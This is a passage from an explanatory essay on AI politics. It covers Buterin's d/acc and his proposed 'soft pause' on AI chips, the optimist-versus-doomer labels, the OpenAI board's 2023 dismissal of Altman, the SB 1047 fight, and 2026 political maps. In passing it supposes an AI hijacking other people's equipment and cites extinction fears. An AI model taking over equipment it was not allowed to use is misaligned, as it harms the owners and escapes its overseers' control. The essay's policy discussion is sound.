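The comparison works for air filters, which would be very hard to turn into a weapon, but less well for AI. A system that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether defender or attacker, and the same company may sell it to both. Some readers worried that AI might favour attackers. One argued that training a machine to manipulate people is fairly simple, while teaching one to protect them from manipulation looks much harder. Another noted that smog and acid rain had done harm for years before anyone fixed them. Buterin's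 rule that version N+1 of a technology often repairs the damage from version N would not help if version N killed everybody.

The essay was still well received. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought it brought together many ideas that people often see as conflicting. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* called Buterin's position more nuanced. A columnist at the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained saw e/acc and its opponents as branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that leads to authoritarianism, but thought d/acc appeared far more nuanced than either.

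In *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes the criticism he found most compelling, which is that there may not be enough time. According to this criticism, people could build all these defences if they had fifty years to prepare, but AGI may be three years away and superintelligence another three, so speeding up the good things isn't enough and someone has to slow down the dangerous ones. He acknowledged that his first essay had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

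His first answer is legal liability. Users, developers and the companies that deploy AI could all be sued for the harm it causes. So could the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. He prefers liability to rules based on the cost of training a model, which he thinks go out of date too fast. A California bill had covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained an excellent one for $6 million.

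If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each provided a signature every week. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so nobody could shut down one company's chips while leaving an army's running.

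Buterin calls this a "soft pause", and it brings him closer to people who want AI slowed than the name "d/acc" suggests. He wants the mechanism built, though he wouldn't use it now. An accelerationist could fairly object that three bodies with the power to stop most of the world's AI chips amount to a central authority, despite d/acc's emphasis on decentralization. The all-or-nothing design limits favouritism, but it doesn't stop the three bodies from pausing AI for a bad reason. Buterin also admits that a pause would only delay AI, since a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

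### The tags by 2026

The d/acc label was attached to more events and funding than "e/acc" had been. In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, hosted a one-day d/acc summit, and the economist Robin Hanson joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). According to 80,000 Hours, which had interviewed Buterin on its podcast, a start-up programme with the theme "def/acc" paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, the programme got an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

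The meaning of "d/acc" also drifted, as that of "e/acc" had. Buterin reported that by January 2025 some people were calling themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". They still favoured decentralization but had dropped defence, the part Buterin considers most important. Because the "d" can stand for four different words, a stranger reading "d/acc" in a profile can't tell which of them the owner cares about.

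In December 2023 the writer Alexey Guzey predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz also expected people to move on to another label within a year. At the time, Mowshowitz was looking for a moderator for a debate between Verdon and an AI safety advocate, and suggested Buterin. More than two years later, Buterin debated Verdon himself on an episode hosted by a16z crypto, a branch of Andreessen's firm. The episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, had "E/acc vs D/acc" in its title.

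According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin argued that a single company or state in control of the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as one with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, while Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. If that summary is accurate, the two men now disagreed largely about whether faster progress disperses power. The answer depends partly on how much computing power the best models need, as Bayeslord had admitted in 2023.

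Buterin stayed outside the debate. *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a 2026 summary of his views, reports that he rejected a suggestion to "work on AGI" because it didn't specify a direction. He proposed instead that Ethereum help people use AI privately and check software for themselves.

On 9 April 2026 Andreessen's firm re-released the debate for its general audience as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The new title and description use Verdon's real name and don't mention e/acc, d/acc or techno-optimism. Perhaps the firm thought that listeners outside cryptocurrency didn't know the labels. That November, the headline of Dellinger's report on the campaign against Anthropic called the campaign's members "the accelerationists", without abbreviating the word.

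## Optimist or doomer: the positions that two labels left out

People who put "e/acc" or "d/acc" in their profiles chose those labels themselves, but reporters and opponents sorted many other people into optimists and doomers, often based on a single opinion. Someone who said that AI might cause a catastrophe was called a doomer, and readers guessed the rest of her views from that label.

### Five questions, two labels

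Five yes-or-no questions show how much those readers had to guess: whether very powerful AI is near, whether catastrophe is a serious possibility, whether technology is good on the whole, whether the law should slow frontier AI (the most capable models), and whether companies should publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them.

Five questions with two possible answers each allow 32 combinations, and the optimist and doomer stereotypes cover two of them. Both stereotypes expect very powerful AI soon, which is a "yes" to the first question, so neither label describes people who hold any of the 16 combinations that begin with "no".

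The number 32 overstates the real variety because the answers are correlated. Someone who fears catastrophe has a reason to want slower progress and private weights. But the correlations would have to be very strong for one answer to reveal the others. If knowing a person's view on catastrophe let you guess each of her other four answers with 80% accuracy, and your mistakes were independent, you would get all four right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With 90% accuracy, you would still get at least one answer wrong for about one person in three. These accuracy rates are invented, and real mistakes would probably cluster, which would make complete matches more common.

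Five well-known people give these answers, as far as their public statements allow a short one:

| | Powerful AI near? | Catastrophe a serious possibility? | Technology good on the whole? | Law should slow frontier AI? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped optimist | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stereotyped doomer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Could be | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
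| Yann LeCun | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vitalik Buterin | Could be | Yes | Yes | Only if liability fails | Yes, for smaller models |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Light rules first | No |
| Timnit Gebru | No | Not from runaway AI | Depends who controls it | Regulate it, whatever the pace | No clear answer |

Yudkowsky comes closest to the stereotyped doomer. In 2023 he wrote in Time that a six-month pause was too little and that "we need to shut it all down". But he has never been an enemy of technology. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him as saying in about 1998 that his temporary meaning of life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" (the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world). In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major investor.

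LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is close to the stereotype of an optimist. He favours open models and has argued against restrictive regulation. *Can Humanity Survive AI* records his answer to the extinction argument in a public debate: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." He agrees that human-level AI is coming, but has repeatedly said it will take years if not decades, and that today's language models won't reach it on their own.

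Buterin attaches conditions to most of his answers. For example, he would use his "soft pause" only if legal liability proved too weak. In a May 2024 post, he described open models that run on ordinary people's hardware as a hedge against a few companies mediating most human thought.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could wipe out humanity and also builds it as fast as almost anyone. According to Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026), he wants governments to require transparency now and add stronger rules if evidence of particular dangers accumulates. He also wants those rules to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done".

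Gebru, who researched bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020, would probably object to the questions. In March 2023, she and her co-authors on a well-known paper about language models replied to the pause letter that the harms came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They wanted regulation to make companies open about their systems and accountable for them. Such rules might slow frontier AI, though that isn't their purpose.

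Nobody in the table matches a stereotype exactly. The labels describe Yudkowsky and LeCun tolerably well, though each clearly departs from his stereotype on one answer, but they describe the other three people poorly.

### Other ways to divide the debate

Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for the grouping of separate opinions into a few exclusive camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns that sorting makes destructive conflict more likely, because sorted groups more easily stereotype each other and overlook people whose views cut across the groups. The paper mainly criticizes a different binary, AI ethics against AI safety. In the caricature, the ethics camp cares about bias and inequality and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, while the safety camp cares about extinction and thinks the excitement is justified. Some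 researchers who also wanted companies restrained criticized the pause letter for neglecting present harms in favor of speculative ones. An accelerationist might call both camps decels, so the optimist–doomer binary hides the disagreement between them.

Bristow and colleagues list nine issues that divide people, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and how much control individuals should have over AI systems. But they describe the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences, which leads to disagreements about urgency, money and regulation. This is a reason to expect people's views on these issues to be fairly strongly correlated, which supports using few labels.

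Bristow and colleagues' remedy includes "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. A safety researcher who asks colleagues to stop quoting their "p(doom)" is one example, and Emmett Shear, who tweeted that he was both a doomer and almost entirely e/acc, seems to be another. Such statements help because members of a group often keep a doubt to themselves, each assuming that nobody else shares it. However, Bristow and colleagues take their evidence about sorting from research on other conflicts and don't measure how sorted opinion on AI was.

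Molly White argues in Citation Needed that effective altruists and accelerationists are too alike. Both assume that superhumanly capable AI is imminent, she says, which leaves little attention for hidden low-paid labour, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights. She thinks this suits the people who stand to profit. The assumption may still be true, and rapid progress since 2023 has made it harder to dismiss. Her point about attention is stronger, because a debate about whether AI will save or destroy the world can easily overlook harms such as an illustrator's lost income.

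A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, gives people like White a side of their own. Its "realists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI, "doomers" worry about the end of the world, and "boosters" worry about losing AI's benefits to overregulation. On each big question, two sides agree with each other and disagree with the third. Realists and doomers agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction is a distraction. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing very fast and that realists refuse to see it.

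The post applies this to the Munk Debate, a public debate where Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI threatens human existence. Their opponents were LeCun, who trusted engineers to solve the problems, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that AI could become such a threat in the near term. An audience expecting two sides would have struggled to reconcile LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments.

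Commenters soon pointed out people who didn't fit neatly into three sides either. Bengio worried about both extinction and concentrated power. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AI was very risky but were building it anyway. One commenter said this position confused the public most. The post's author conceded that it is easier to sort positions than people.

Before the OpenAI crisis, reporters could already draw on accounts that described more than two camps. In March, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several competing groups. In September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people worried about the far future from people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use.

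A single scale can still put people with very different views side by side. Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?*, a 2026 website, orders public figures from "doom" to "bloom". Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, appears between Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts superintelligence within years, and Geoffrey Hinton, who fears it. Gebru is a few places further along. All four expect trouble, but Zitron and Kokotajlo disagree about nearly all the reasons to expect it.

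### Why the board dismissed Altman

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was the most famous event that the press explained with the two labels. The Economist called it the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers" and "boomers", though it noted that Altman seemed to sympathize with both. The Independent reported that eight hours after the dismissal, a young accelerationist who ran an AI business told his followers, "We really are at war now", and blamed doomers. Early in 2024 the British magazine Prospect still wrote that the affair "appeared to be" a debate between two schools of thought about the dangers of AI.

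The board had given a different reason on the day. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), it said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. Three days later Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that he had checked, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear described himself as a doomer, so he had good reason to welcome a safety explanation.

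Later accounts mostly agree with the statement. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. OpenAI had reinstated Altman by then and had an interest in a finding that its products were not the problem, but the directors who dismissed him agree with the review on this point.

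More evidence came in May 2026 from testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder whose worries had started the process, confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

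Altman denied being dishonest, and the witnesses had their own quarrels with him. But Sutskever's memo and the board's statement both predate the lawsuit, so nobody wrote them to help Musk. They are also good evidence of what the directors believed about Altman, whether or not those beliefs were correct.

Fears about AI help to explain why the board took candour so seriously. OpenAI's founders gave a non-profit board power over the company because they thought the technology might be dangerous, and directors who worry about that danger will mind more if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. But these fears don't show that the board wanted OpenAI to slow down, which is what most readers would have understood from "doomers against accelerationists".

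### Who wanted SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 is a fairer test of the labels, because people had to say whether they were for or against it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

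At the extremes, the labels matched people's positions on SB 1047. Andreessen's firm and LeCun opposed the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI's position was harder to predict. Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk and asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, but his company opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which The Economist had placed with the doomers, asked for amendments. After it got many of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk, who ran a competing AI company, said it was a tough call and came out in favour.

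Others in the fight over the bill were not known as doomers or accelerationists. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, though actors' main objection to AI was the use of digital copies of their faces and voices. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who worried about its effect on academic research and open models.

The Economist had also suggested a commercial version of the binary, in which early leaders with private models welcome strict rules and smaller firms trying to catch up resist them. Companies' positions on SB 1047 fit this version no better. OpenAI and Google were leaders but opposed the bill, while Musk supported it even though his company xAI was trying to catch up. Meta does fit, since it published its weights and opposed the bill.

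### A yes or no in Ottawa

On 31 January 2024, a Canadian parliamentary committee held a hearing on Bill C-27, which included a law on AI. With her time nearly gone, Conservative member Michelle Rempel Garner asked two professors for a yes or no on effective accelerationism, which she equated with self-regulation by industry. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that Andrew Clement replied, "Absolutely no." Nicolas Papernot instead said that the process needed consultation with more stakeholders, and Rempel Garner agreed.

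Clement's "no" would make him a doomer if there were only two sides. But in his opening statement he had said that the leaders of the technology giants were the loudest voices driving public fear and deserved scepticism. He wanted regulation but opposed the AI part of the bill. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024) records him asking for that part to be redrafted, partly because the government had held 36 meetings with American technology giants and only nine with Canadian civil society organizations.

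Papernot thought the bill inadequate too, but he complained that Canada was falling behind on research funding and computing power. He warned that the law would achieve nothing if there were no Canadian AI left to regulate. He wanted better rules and more AI research, which is perhaps why he didn't say yes or no.

### The case for two sides

The binary has a reasonable defence, because speed is a real choice and sometimes the only one available. A laboratory trains its next model this year or waits, and a governor signs a bill or vetoes it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Someone with subtle opinions about open weights still has to decide whether to sign such a request.

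Coalitions also need names, and a label that names a side is accurate for a group like e/acc. The Independent found that its supporters felt no need to agree on every point and cared far more about what they opposed. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* says there is no short way to say "I'd like more safety guardrails for AI" without sounding like someone who wants the government to lock down research. This moderate position has plenty of supporters, but people tend to use the labels that already exist.

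Some people do hold views at the two extremes, and by 2026 political donors had also split into two camps. Vox reports that accelerationists, including leading investors in OpenAI, put $100 million into a political fund backing candidates who would override state AI laws. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival fund.

This defence works for one decision at a time, but the label can mislead when people carry it over to the next. Many of the July 2026 signatories worked for the companies developing AI fastest, and they included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anyone who had labelled OpenAI "accelerationist" after SB 1047 would not have expected its chief scientist to sign.

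### Two maps from 2026

Vox's March 2026 article keeps the two poles but puts the industry's leaders between them. At one end are accelerationists, and at the other are doomers, who think extinction is all but certain unless someone radically constrains AI. Anthropic leans towards caution, and OpenAI, Google and Meta lean towards speed. This is a clear improvement on two labels, because it can describe Anthropic's Dario Amodei as worried about AI without implying that he wants to ban it.

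Some of what Vox reports doesn't fit on its line, though. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company. The dispute was about what the state may do with AI, and someone who wants the fastest possible progress could take either side. Anthropic's position on the line was also changing, because in February it had cited competition and dropped its promise to stop training stronger models if they outgrew its ability to control them.

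Justen describes several "tribes" instead. The AI safety tribe is split over whether Anthropic is a cautious leader or a hypocrite. A left-leaning tribe that grew out of research on bias often dislikes AI products more than people who fear extinction do. In Trump's coalition, a "Tech Right" that absorbed much of e/acc competes with populists who distrust technology companies. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that depends on a major funder of AI safety, but writes frankly in the guide about the AI safety tribe's feuds.

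The split between optimists and doomers can't explain the Senate's July 2025 vote on state AI regulation, but the additional positions can. Allies of the Tech Right tried to punish states for regulating AI, and the Senate rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1. Its opponents included Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, as well as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Many of these opponents shared a concern about job losses and child safety and a distrust of large companies, and few of them said much about extinction.

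Even this guide leaves out people who lack an organization. Justen mentions Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", as important as electricity but not a new species, and declines to call its supporters a tribe because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. That is sensible in a guide to political groups, but it means a common view can go unnamed because nobody has paid to promote it.

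Not everyone in power belongs consistently to one group. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes the Trump administration as wavering between two incompatible stories about AI. An executive order of 2 June attributes American innovation to the absence of burdensome regulation, but two sections later gives the director of the National Security Agency and other security officials a role in overseeing AI.
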